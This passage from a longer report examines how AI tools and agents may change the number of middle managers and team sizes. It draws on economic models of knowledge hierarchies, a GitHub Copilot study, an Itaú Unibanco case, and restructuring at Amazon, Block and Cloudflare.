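*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to this theory. In the paper's latest version, from May 2025, people differ in the share of problems they can solve, from none to all. Each person works on problems or helps others with theirs, and a firm has at most two levels. All AI agents have the same fixed level of knowledge, and firms rent computing power to run them. Autonomous AI can work on problems itself or answer workers' questions, while advice-only AI can only answer questions.

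A key assumption is that computing power is plentiful compared with human time, so there are more AI agents than people can work with. Some autonomous agents therefore work alone, and renting one costs exactly what it would earn alone. Advice-only agents cannot work alone, so the surplus ones sit idle and their price falls to zero.

The second assumption is that there is more work than people and agents can do together, so nobody is unemployed. Ide and Talamàs also consider what happens if computing power outgrows the available work. In that case, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, and those who know more specialise in the problems it can't solve.

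The next table shows results for the parameter values that Ide and Talamàs use in their charts. Each question takes half of a manager's time for the period, and knowledge is spread evenly across the population. A solved problem is worth $100. "Managers" are people who specialise in helping workers, either human or AI.

| | Managers per 100 people | Pay of the least knowledgeable person | Pay of the most knowledgeable person |
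|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | $36 | $158 |
| Autonomous AI that solves 42.5% of problems | 47 | $27 | $200 |
| Autonomous AI that solves 85% | 15 | $43 | $200 |
| Advice-only AI that solves 42.5% | 19 | $43 | $156 |
| Advice-only AI that solves 85% | 2 | $85 | $124 |

Autonomous AI that knows only as much as an ordinary worker nearly doubles the number of human managers. The AI serves as cheap labor, and the most knowledgeable managers switch to supervising it. Human workers still need help, so some of the more knowledgeable ones become managers. The least knowledgeable people are worse off because they compete with the AI and get help from less knowledgeable managers than before.

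If the AI knows as much as a manager, it provides cheap managers instead, and some of the less knowledgeable human managers go back to routine work. The least knowledgeable people now gain, because the AI helps them solve problems they couldn't solve alone. With these values, they gain once the AI can solve more than about 71% of problems.

The people who always lose from autonomous AI are those who can solve exactly the same share of problems as it can. Someone who can solve 85% of problems earns about $100 without AI, but only $85 once an equally capable agent costs that much. The most knowledgeable people gain from both kinds of autonomous AI because they can use cheap agents for routine work. Ide and Talamàs find exceptions if questions take up too much of a manager's time or if the AI can solve every problem.

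Advice-only AI favours the least knowledgeable people. It doesn't compete with them for routine work, and its advice is free, so they keep everything they produce with its help. The most knowledgeable people lose many of the workers who used to need their help. Total output is lower than with autonomous AI because some computing power goes unused.

AI also changes team sizes in this example. Without AI, teams range from two to about 8.5 workers, and the most knowledgeable managers lead the largest. With the weaker autonomous AI, the most knowledgeable manager supervises only about 3.5 agents but earns more than before because the agents are so cheap. The least knowledgeable of the original managers also supervise about 3.5 agents, up from two workers. With the stronger AI, the largest teams grow to about 13, and every remaining manager has a larger team than before.

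In an older version of the paper (Ide and Talamàs 2024, *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*), AI at the level of a worker makes two-level firms smaller and more centralised, meaning that workers pass more of their problems up to managers. AI at the level of a manager makes these firms larger and less centralised.

Most real AI products fall between advice-only and autonomous AI. The early Copilot trials, in which beginners gained most, fit advice-only AI. The fall in junior hiring fits autonomous AI at a worker's level, for which the model predicts more managers. But whether an agent counts as a worker or a manager depends on how skilled the people around it are. Ide and Talamàs point out that the same AI could be at a worker's level in a rich country and at a manager's level in a poorer one. Similarly, an agent might create management jobs at a firm with excellent engineers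 but replace managers at a firm with weaker ones.

### Why teams may get smaller before they get larger

In Ide and Talamàs's model, the AI's failures are obvious. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, assume instead that AI makes mistakes only a knowledgeable person can spot, so somebody has to check its work. The firm in their model employs workers and senior experts. The experts stand in for middle managers, since they handle exceptions and check quality. The firm also chooses how knowledgeable its workers should be, given that more knowledgeable workers cost more but ask fewer questions.

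Xu and colleagues consider four ways to use AI:

- **Doing workers' tasks:** AI does the easier tasks and workers check the results. The firm hires fewer but more knowledgeable workers.
- **Helping workers:** AI helps workers with problems that are too hard for them, and experts check the results. The firm can hire less knowledgeable workers.
- **Replacing experts' answers:** Workers ask the AI first, and experts check the work that follows. The firm again hires less knowledgeable workers.
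- **Helping experts:** AI helps experts answer questions faster. This also leads the firm to hire less knowledgeable workers.

Xu and colleagues find that the span of control can first narrow and then widen in all four cases, but for different reasons. When AI does workers' tasks, the firm soon needs fewer workers, but those who remain still have nearly as many questions. Later, the firm hires workers who know so much that they rarely need an expert.

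In the other three cases, the span narrows at first because less knowledgeable workers ask more questions. It widens once AI saves experts more time than the extra questions take. When AI replaces experts' answers, the span narrows suddenly as the firm adopts it, then widens as the AI improves.

The next table shows two of the cases at an early and a later stage, using values from the paper's charts. In the first case, AI does 40% of workers' tasks in the early stage and 80% in the later stage, with an error rate of 10%. In the second, AI cuts the time experts need per question by 25% in the early stage and 75% in the later stage.

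| | Doing workers' tasks | Helping experts |
|---|---|---|
| Workers per expert before AI | 3.37 | 3.57 |
| Workers per expert, early stage | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Workers per expert, later stage | 5.84 | 5.97 |
| Experts needed for the same work, early stage | −18% | +10% |
| Experts needed for the same work, later stage | −66% | −40% |

In the second case, workers solve 65% of problems alone before AI. Once AI lets experts answer faster, questions cost the firm less, so it hires workers who can solve only 49% alone. The share of problems that reach an expert rises from 35% to 51%. Each question takes 25% less expert time, but the firm needs 10% more expert time in total because workers ask more questions.

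Xu and colleagues warn firms not to remove layers of management early, because they could lose the people who handle exceptions just when they need them most. The table supports this warning for firms that use AI to help experts. The case for it is weaker for firms that use AI to do workers' tasks, because they need fewer experts for the same work from the start. Their span narrows only because the number of workers falls even faster than the number of experts. They would still need more experts if their total work grew enough.

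The early narrowing is also small in both examples, and whether it happens depends on the share of problems people could solve before AI. In the model's equations, having AI do workers' tasks narrows the span only if workers could solve less than half of their problems. Using AI to help workers or experts narrows it only if they could solve more than half. The equations contain no dates, so they can't show whether the early stage lasts ten years or is already over.

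*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of having people check it, which pushes firms to use output nobody has checked. A firm that stops checking can immediately give each manager a larger team, but its mistakes build up unnoticed.

### Models in which teams grow from the start

Two models mentioned earlier predict flatter firms without an early narrowing. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* reaches this result by assuming that the cost of more capable AI rises no faster than the pay of more skilled people. It shows what a cost-minimising firm should do, not what firms actually do.

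In *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, AI reduces the time a manager spends on each worker, down to a minimum set by decisions that nobody can easily test beforehand. In one numerical example, each worker initially takes 30% of a manager's time, and that share can never fall below 6%. A manager can therefore support 3.3 workers at first and at most 16.7 later. By the model's formula, a firm with 400 workers would go from five layers to three as managers approached that limit.

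The number of managers who remain in the long run depends on the height of the floor, which is assumed rather than measured. The floor could also fall if AI made it cheap to try several options before choosing one.

### What managers do besides answering questions

All these models leave out much of what middle managers do. In Ide and Talamàs's model, everyone can see exactly how much each person knows, so nobody has to judge performance. Workers do as much as they can without encouragement and never argue over whose project comes first. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg mention a separate line of research in which managers monitor their subordinates, but monitoring is not part of the knowledge hierarchy.

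The "manager" in these models is therefore more like a senior developer than an engineering manager. An AI that answered every technical question would not do most of an engineering manager's work, such as hiring people and settling conflicts.

Adding this work to the span formula makes a large difference. Suppose each worker also needs 5% of the manager's time for motivation, feedback and disputes:

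| | Exceptions only | With 5% of the manager's time per person |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 6.7 |
| Workers solve 80% of problems alone | 25 | 11.1 |
| They also take on three times as many | 8.3 | 5.9 |
| Workers solve every problem alone | No limit | 20 |

Even if AI handled every exception, a manager could look after only 20 people. This limit doesn't apply to AI agents, which don't need motivating and don't compete for promotion. A firm with fewer developers and many more agents might therefore need fewer engineering managers but just as many people to handle exceptions.

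Responsibility may not grow in proportion to the size of the team. One person can be accountable for a payment system whether five or fifty people work on it. But if that person has to understand every important change before approving it, their work grows with the team's output, which again limits the team's size.

### Observations that would tell the models apart

Some of these models make opposite predictions, so firms' own records could help show which is closest to the truth.

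| Observation | Model it would support |
|---|---|
| Spans narrow after a firm adopts AI and widen as the AI improves | Xu and colleagues |
| New workers need more knowledge where AI does their tasks, and less where it helps them | Xu and colleagues |
| Spans widen from the start, then level off because each worker still needs some of the manager's time for decisions | *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* |
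| Good workers become managers, and the best managers mostly supervise agents | Ide and Talamàs, with autonomous AI at a worker's level |
| The least knowledgeable managers return to routine work, and remaining teams grow | Ide and Talamàs, with autonomous AI at a manager's level |
| Workers ask far fewer questions, but spans hardly change | None of them; managing people probably sets the limit |

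To test these predictions, a firm would have to record how many managers it has, how many problems each worker takes on, how many they pass up to managers and how long each one takes to answer, both before and after it adopts AI. With only a count of managers, it could mistake a boom in demand for an effect of AI on management. It would also need to know who gets the hardest work, because if the best managers take on the most difficult projects, their teams may shrink even if AI makes every question quicker to answer.

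Official reporting lines can also mislead, because a senior developer may answer questions from ten colleagues without managing any of them. If AI halved the number of questions, the firm would need less of that developer's time, but its organisation chart would look the same. Code reviews and support requests would show the change much sooner.

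## Teams and companies that work with fewer managers

Code reviews and requests for help are publicly visible on GitHub, so researchers can measure whether developers with AI rely less on one another. When GitHub gave Copilot to some developers, they did more coding and less coordinating. Large companies have also been removing layers of management, but there is little sign that AI was already doing the managers' work at the time, and some of that work has passed to people with other job titles.

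### How Copilot changed the work of maintainers

*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) studied maintainers, the developers who run open-source projects. As a project becomes popular, its maintainers have to sort more bug reports, answer more requests and check more of other people's changes. In June 2022, GitHub began charging $10 a month for Copilot but offered it free to maintainers of leading projects, which it identified with an internal ranking.

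Maintainers whose best-ranked project fell just inside the cut-off could use Copilot free for a year, after which GitHub checked the ranking again. Those just outside had to pay or get free access another way. GitHub kept its formula and the cut-off secret, so nobody could manipulate their ranking to qualify. Developers within 100 places of the cut-off on either side should therefore be similar, and Hoffmann and colleagues compared them as if GitHub had given out Copilot at random.

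| Share of a developer's recorded activity | Just outside the cut-off | Just inside |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | about 44% | about 49% |
| Project management | about 40% | about 30% |
| Everything else | about 16% | about 21% |

Coding's share of actions rose by 5.4 percentage points, and project management's share fell by 10. These shares don't measure working hours, since a single action, such as closing a bug report, can take a minute or a day.

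Developers with free access to Copilot closed more issues (bug reports and requests) while asking fewer people for reviews and assigning less work to others. They also saved more changes directly to projects and submitted slightly fewer pull requests, which need someone else's approval. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that developers were getting help from Copilot that they would once have sought from a person. In the models of hierarchy, that would let each manager support more people.

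The less able half of the developers changed most, whether Hoffmann and colleagues judged ability by a developer's followers, years on GitHub, achievement badges or how central they were to their projects. If the same happens in companies, managers would save the most time on the people who usually need the most help. But everyone in the study helped run a leading project, so even the less able half were not beginners.

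The size of the shift is hard to believe. About 10% of developers just outside the cut-off ever used Copilot, compared with about 16% just inside it. If that 16% were typical maintainers and all of them gave up all project management, the average share would fall by only about six points, not ten. Hoffmann and colleagues also estimate that eligible developers worked in projects with 79% fewer other people, although most of them never used Copilot in the first year. The shift towards coding also appears with other methods of comparison, so its direction is believable. But the secret ranking may have separated developers who already worked differently.

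The fall in project management also shrank over time, peaking at about 27% in the third quarter after the launch and later settling at about 8%. Some developers probably lost free access when GitHub rechecked the ranking. In GitHub's *Inside the research*, Hoffmann describes the results as strongest in the first year. GitHub helped fund the study. One of the five authors works at GitHub and another at its owner, Microsoft.

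The result may not hold for coding agents, because Hoffmann and colleagues count reviewing other people's code as project management. Autocomplete reduced the need to ask for help without giving anyone large numbers of finished changes to review. Developers with agents submit many more pull requests, so a maintainer who reviews them may now do more project management than before Copilot existed.

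### One engineer in place of a squad of four

*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a more drastic change at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank. The bank had planned for a team of four to spend six three-week sprints building a digital signature service for people without an account. One senior engineer built it with four AI agents in August and September 2025.

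One agent turned the bank's goals into requirements, and another read the existing code and wrote detailed specifications. GitHub Copilot then wrote the business rules and screens under the engineer's close review, while the agent Devin built routine infrastructure on its own. The engineer had eight years of experience, four of them with the bank's systems.

The engineer finished all five features in three sprints and accepted 90% of the AI-written code without structural changes. All 113 integration tests passed, but they had to, because the bank's systems would not release a feature until its tests passed. Checks before release found one defect, which affected accessibility for disabled users, and nobody found any after release.

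Vilas Boas and colleagues report that staffing cost R$60,000 instead of the planned R$492,000, a saving of 88%, or more than 85% after paying for the AI tools. Nearly all of this comes from comparing three sprints of one person's time with 24 in the plan. But by the squad's own record of four to five features every four sprints, the plan was generous:

| | Plan | Squad's past pace | One engineer with agents |
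|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Sprints for five features | 6 | 4–5 | 3 |
| Total engineer-sprints | 24 | 16–20 | 3 |

Compared with the squad's past pace, the project saved 25% to 40% of the calendar time, rather than half, and 81% to 85% of the engineers' time.

Another comparison in the paper is unusable because its figures are inconsistent. Vilas Boas and colleagues report that the work needed for each point on the bank's complexity scale fell from 8.93 hours to 2.2. They call this a 51% reduction, but it would be about 75%. At 2.2 hours a point, the project's 890 points would have taken 1,958 hours, or more than 200 hours a week for nine weeks. Elsewhere in the paper, 2.2 is the number of points completed per hour, so hours per point and points per hour may have been mixed up.

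The engineer also had more human help than the title suggests. An accessibility specialist signed off on features, a human reviewer approved each release, and the squad's engineering managers reviewed the results every sprint. The engineer completed more pieces of work, but each still took 15 to 20 days from start to finish because it had to wait for people outside the squad. The project removed three engineers from the squad, but not the managers above it.

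One success is weak evidence of how often this would work. The engineer co-wrote the paper, no second squad built the same thing for comparison, and a failed attempt would probably not have led to this paper. The bank's code and detailed records are confidential, so outsiders can't check them. But the tools used are now more than a year old, and Vilas Boas and colleagues expect the same arrangement to achieve more today.

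They don't recommend it as a general model, because nobody can take over quickly if the only person who understands a product leaves. They suggest pairs of engineers who each check how the other directs the agents, with a product specialist shared between several pairs. They also think larger teams remain worthwhile when people disagree about what to build, or when a mistake would do a lot of damage.

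The case supports the idea that AI complements experts, since the engineer's knowledge of the bank replaced three colleagues' checks. But there is no sign that the engineer was paid more. The plan allowed about R$20,500 per engineer per sprint, and the project cost R$20,000. If that cost reflects the engineer's actual pay, the bank kept the whole gain.

### How much coordination a smaller team saves

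Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute much of the time saved to fewer handovers. With an agent, the engineer took minutes to settle questions that used to require waiting days for a specialist in another discipline.

A team of n people has n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs who may need to talk to each other. A team of eight has 28 pairs, the planned squad of four had six, a team of three has three, and a single engineer has none.

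A manager can save a large team many of these conversations. If eight developers each talk only to their manager, the team needs eight regular conversations instead of up to 28. In a team of three, going through a manager takes three conversations, the same number as talking directly. A very small team therefore doesn't need a manager just to pass on information, although it may still need one to hire people or settle disputes.

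What happens to middle managers depends on what the company does with the people it no longer needs on each team. Suppose it has three teams of eight, and AI lets three people do the work of eight:

| Arrangement | Developers | Pairs within teams | Pairs of teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI: three teams of eight | 24 | 84 | 3 |
| Same work: three teams of three | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| More work: eight teams of three | 24 | 24 | 28 |

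If the company keeps the same three projects, it has far less to coordinate. If it keeps all 24 developers and starts five more projects, developers still have fewer conversations within their teams, but the number of pairs of teams that could disrupt each other's work rises from three to 28. Preventing such conflicts is a large part of a middle manager's job. There would be few of them if the projects were independent, but there could be many if all eight teams were changing the same payment system.

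### Amazon's larger teams and later layoffs

Amazon set out to cut layers of management before it gave AI as a reason. In a September 2024 memo, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told each division to raise the number of individual contributors (staff who manage nobody) per manager by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. He wrote that rapid hiring had added too many managers and layers, and complained of "pre-meetings for the pre-meetings for the decision meetings". He mentioned generative AI in the memo only as one of the businesses Amazon was investing in.

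Suppose a division had 100 managers and 1,000 other staff. It could reach the target by dismissing about 13 managers or by moving 12 into jobs without direct reports. The second method would leave 88 managers and 1,012 other staff. Nobody would lose their job, and the company's wage bill might barely change.

Amazon seems to have relied on methods of this kind at first. A spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the aim was fewer layers, not necessarily fewer managers, and that the company was considering larger teams and other roles for managers. Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon had beaten the target early, by March 2025. Shibu (2025), in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy Says the 'Way to Get Ahead' at Amazon*, reports that the company combined teams and demoted some managers without widespread layoffs.

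A 15% increase in the number of people per manager doesn't remove a layer by itself. With ten people per manager at every level, 10,000 workers need 1,000 first-line managers, 100 managers above them, ten above those and one at the top. With 11.5 people per manager, they need about 870, 76, seven and one, so there are still four layers. Reducing that to three would take about 22 people per manager at every level. A company can remove layers with a smaller increase if some managers have only two or three reports and it merges their teams, which may be what Amazon did.

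Amazon then announced in October 2025 that it would cut about 14,000 corporate jobs, and about 16,000 more in January 2026 (Amazon, 2026). Both times, the head of human resources, Beth Galetti, said the company was reducing layers and bureaucracy. In October, she also said that AI was letting companies innovate much faster, so Amazon needed to be leaner.

Days later, Jassy told investors that the October cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", according to Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). He blamed the number of people and layers that Amazon had added while growing. Yet in June he had predicted that generative AI would shrink Amazon's corporate workforce over the coming years, according to the German broadcaster DW.

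These accounts are compatible if Amazon was cutting old layers while preparing for a future with more AI. But Amazon did not name any management task that AI had taken over, or say how many of the 30,000 jobs belonged to managers, so the cuts are weak evidence that AI can replace managers.

Galetti said in October that teams were already moving faster after the earlier flattening, but gave no figures. In January, Galetti said Amazon did not plan to announce broad cuts every few months. A smaller round of cuts in December 2026 affected fewer than 1,000 people in the Kindle, books, Amazon Business and human resources divisions, according to *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units* (Betz, 2026).

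### Block's plan to do without middle managers

The payments company Block says openly that AI should replace middle management. It cut about 4,000 employees, or 40% of its staff, in February 2026, according to Payments Dive. Weeks later, chief executive Jack Dorsey and board member Roelof Botha, a venture capitalist, explained their plan for the company. Munis (2026) describes Dorsey as expecting middle management to disappear completely.

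In *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, Dorsey and Botha argue that hierarchies exist mainly to carry information. One person can manage only a few others, so large organisations need layers, and each layer slows information down. Block's staff mostly work remotely and leave written records of their decisions, code and problems. Dorsey and Botha want AI to turn those records into a constantly updated account of what people are building and where they are stuck. Employees could then consult it instead of waiting for a manager to tell them.

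They want everyone to have one of three roles:

- **Individual contributors** build and run a part of the system, using the AI's picture of the company to make their own decisions.
- **Directly responsible individuals** take charge of a problem that crosses several teams. One might spend 90 days on why a certain group of merchants is leaving, with authority to draw people from other teams.
- **Player-coaches** write code or design products themselves and also help the people around them develop.

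Much of a middle manager's work remains in this plan. The directly responsible individuals coordinate teams and set priorities, and the player-coaches look after people. Dorsey and Botha also leave new situations, ethical questions and high-stakes decisions to humans, and these are the exceptions that managers handle in the models of hierarchy.

The plan also depends on what people write down. At Itaú, undocumented behaviour in old systems was the most common cause of rework. If two engineers are quietly avoiding each other, Block's records will show that the project is late, but they may not show why.

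Dorsey and Botha admit that earlier attempts to do without hierarchy had problems. Spotify returned to more conventional management as it grew, many people left Zappos after it abolished managers' titles, and Valve's flat structure was hard to extend beyond a few hundred people. They argue that those companies lacked technology that could coordinate work. This argument is plausible for passing on information but less so for managers' other work, and they offer no measurements from Block.

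AI was probably not running Block in this way when the company made the cuts. In their essay, Dorsey and Botha say the change is in its early stages and expect parts of it to break. In July, Block released Buzz, a workspace that AI agents can join as members and that logs each agent's actions under its own identity, according to PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026). The release shows that Block is building tools for agents and people to work together, but not that those tools have replaced managers' judgement.

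Dorsey said in August that Block was developing and releasing products faster despite its smaller staff, and that other companies could do the same (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). This is the company's own claim, made six months after the cuts. A company can release products faster for a while by dropping weaker projects or postponing maintenance, and problems caused by losing experienced people may take longer to appear.

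In October, Block's finance and operating chief, Amrita Ahuja, still described the new organisation as a frontier the company was heading into. She also expected AI agents to appear on more companies' organisation charts, according to Rogelberg's *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (2026).

Block's size makes it harder to tell what AI contributed. If a company with 10,000 employees, 1,000 of them managers, cuts 40% of its managers and 40% of its other staff, it has 400 fewer managers, but each one has as many people to manage as before, on average. Only a fall in the number of managers relative to other staff would suggest that managing takes less work, and even that could have other causes.

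### How many companies are removing layers

*AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) reports that about 41% of 15,000 professionals surveyed by the consultancy Korn Ferry said their companies had trimmed management layers the previous year. The share of companies that did so could be very different. If one company with 1,000 employees removes a layer and 99 companies with ten employees each do not, about half of all employees would report a cut, but only 1% of companies would have made one.

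The figure also doesn't show how many managers left or why. Someone whose company merged two small departments would give the same answer as someone at Block. Rising interest rates and over-hiring after the pandemic, which also make the data on junior hiring harder to interpret, could have led companies to cut managers too.

Cloudflare, which helps websites run quickly and safely, cut about 20% of its staff in spring 2026 while reporting record revenue. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the vast majority of those cut were "measurers". Goldman explains that Prince's term covers finance, legal and internal audit staff as well as middle managers, so it doesn't show how many were managers. Prince said the company had kept "builders" such as engineers and had a record number of vacancies. His account fits the idea that cheaper software raises demand for the people who make it, but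 he was also defending an unpopular decision.

In 2024, the research firm Gartner forecast that by 2026, a fifth of organisations would use AI to remove more than half of their middle management posts. Korn Ferry's 41% figure does not confirm this forecast, because removing one layer somewhere in a company is far easier than removing half of its middle managers. If half were removed and the rest of the workforce stayed the same size, each remaining manager would have to supervise twice as many people. Amazon's target was 15% more people per manager, and Jassy did not attribute it to AI.

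Goldman wrote in June 2026 that flattening was still far from mainstream and that the biggest changes were at technologically advanced companies. Most organisations were in the early stages of adopting AI, and many lacked the systems to automate coordination. Block's plan matches Gartner's description, but a few companies like Block make up far less than a fifth of all organisations. With less than a month of 2026 left, Gartner's forecast looks much too high.

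### What happens to the managers who remain

Some of a manager's work looks easy to automate. Andy Williamson, who runs a training company, told Goldman that a mid-level manager can spend about a third of the week in meetings, mostly to coordinate people, and that software can now do this coordination. This is one executive's rough estimate, but it gives a sense of how much teams could grow.

Suppose a manager works 40 hours a week and has ten direct reports, so each takes up four hours. A third of that time goes to meetings. If AI makes every meeting unnecessary, each person needs only two hours and 40 minutes, and the manager can supervise 15 people. The company could then operate with a third fewer managers. To operate with half as many, it would have to save half of each manager's time, which means also automating some of the hiring, feedback and decisions.

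A company can also remove managers first and hope that the time savings follow. If a manager's team grows from ten to 15 and the meetings continue, the same work takes 60 hours a week instead of 40. A manager who still works 40 hours has two hours and 40 minutes for each person, and meetings take half of that. This leaves half as much time per person as before for everything else, such as giving feedback or noticing that someone is about to resign.

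Neither outcome would appear in a count of managers, at least at first. Larger teams could look like a success for a year or two, until good people leave or a conflict between two projects becomes expensive. Companies also have little to help them choose a safe team size. NBC10 Boston reported after Jassy's memo that corporations had long struggled to find more than anecdotal evidence on the right balance between managers and other staff.

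Managers are also gaining work. Williamson says they increasingly have to direct several AI agents to the right tasks and check their work. Managers who used Claude Code did slightly better than software workers on Anthropic's measure of success, so many may be able to do this. But time spent managing agents leaves less for managing people, unless the agents save at least as much time elsewhere.

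Contractor and Taska found in job adverts that earlier office software raised demand for management skills, which is another reason to doubt that demand for management will fall. But AI agents can sometimes coordinate projects by themselves, which that software could not do.

### Fewer managers or less managing

When a company removes a manager, software may take over the work, or the company may discover that some of it was unnecessary, as the pre-meetings Jassy described at Amazon probably were. Otherwise, the work passes to the remaining managers or to the people the manager supervised. Fortune concluded from Amazon's changes that employees there would have to manage themselves more.

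A company can remove managers from its organisation chart without reducing the amount of managing its staff do. Suppose a department with 100 developers and ten full-time managers abolishes the manager title. It appoints the ten former managers and ten of the developers as player-coaches, and all 20 spend half the week on coaching and coordination. Managing still takes up the equivalent of ten full-time jobs, but official statistics might count all 20 player-coaches as developers.

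Developers' work is also becoming more like management. The engineer at Itaú gave four agents their tasks, decided how closely to watch each one and corrected their mistakes. If the 90 developers in this example who aren't player-coaches each spent a quarter of the week supervising agents, their supervision would add up to the time of 22.5 full-time people, more than twice what the department used to spend on managers.

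Supervising an AI agent is a smaller job than managing a person, but someone still has to set its goals, check its work and handle exceptions. Those tasks require knowing the system well, so they are more likely to go to senior developers than to displaced managers who haven't written code for years.

The fall in junior hiring could also reduce the need for managers, even if AI did no coordinating, because juniors need more feedback and training than experienced colleagues. Two teams of five senior developers may share a manager, while a team with four juniors could need a full-time manager of its own. If firms resume junior hiring, they may need more managers again.

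Changes in expert pay are also harder to interpret when experts take over managers' work. Suppose a company removes a manager and gives a senior developer a $15,000 raise to take over setting priorities and settling technical disputes. In the pay data, the developer's experience would seem to have become more valuable, although the raise is for doing part of a manager's job.
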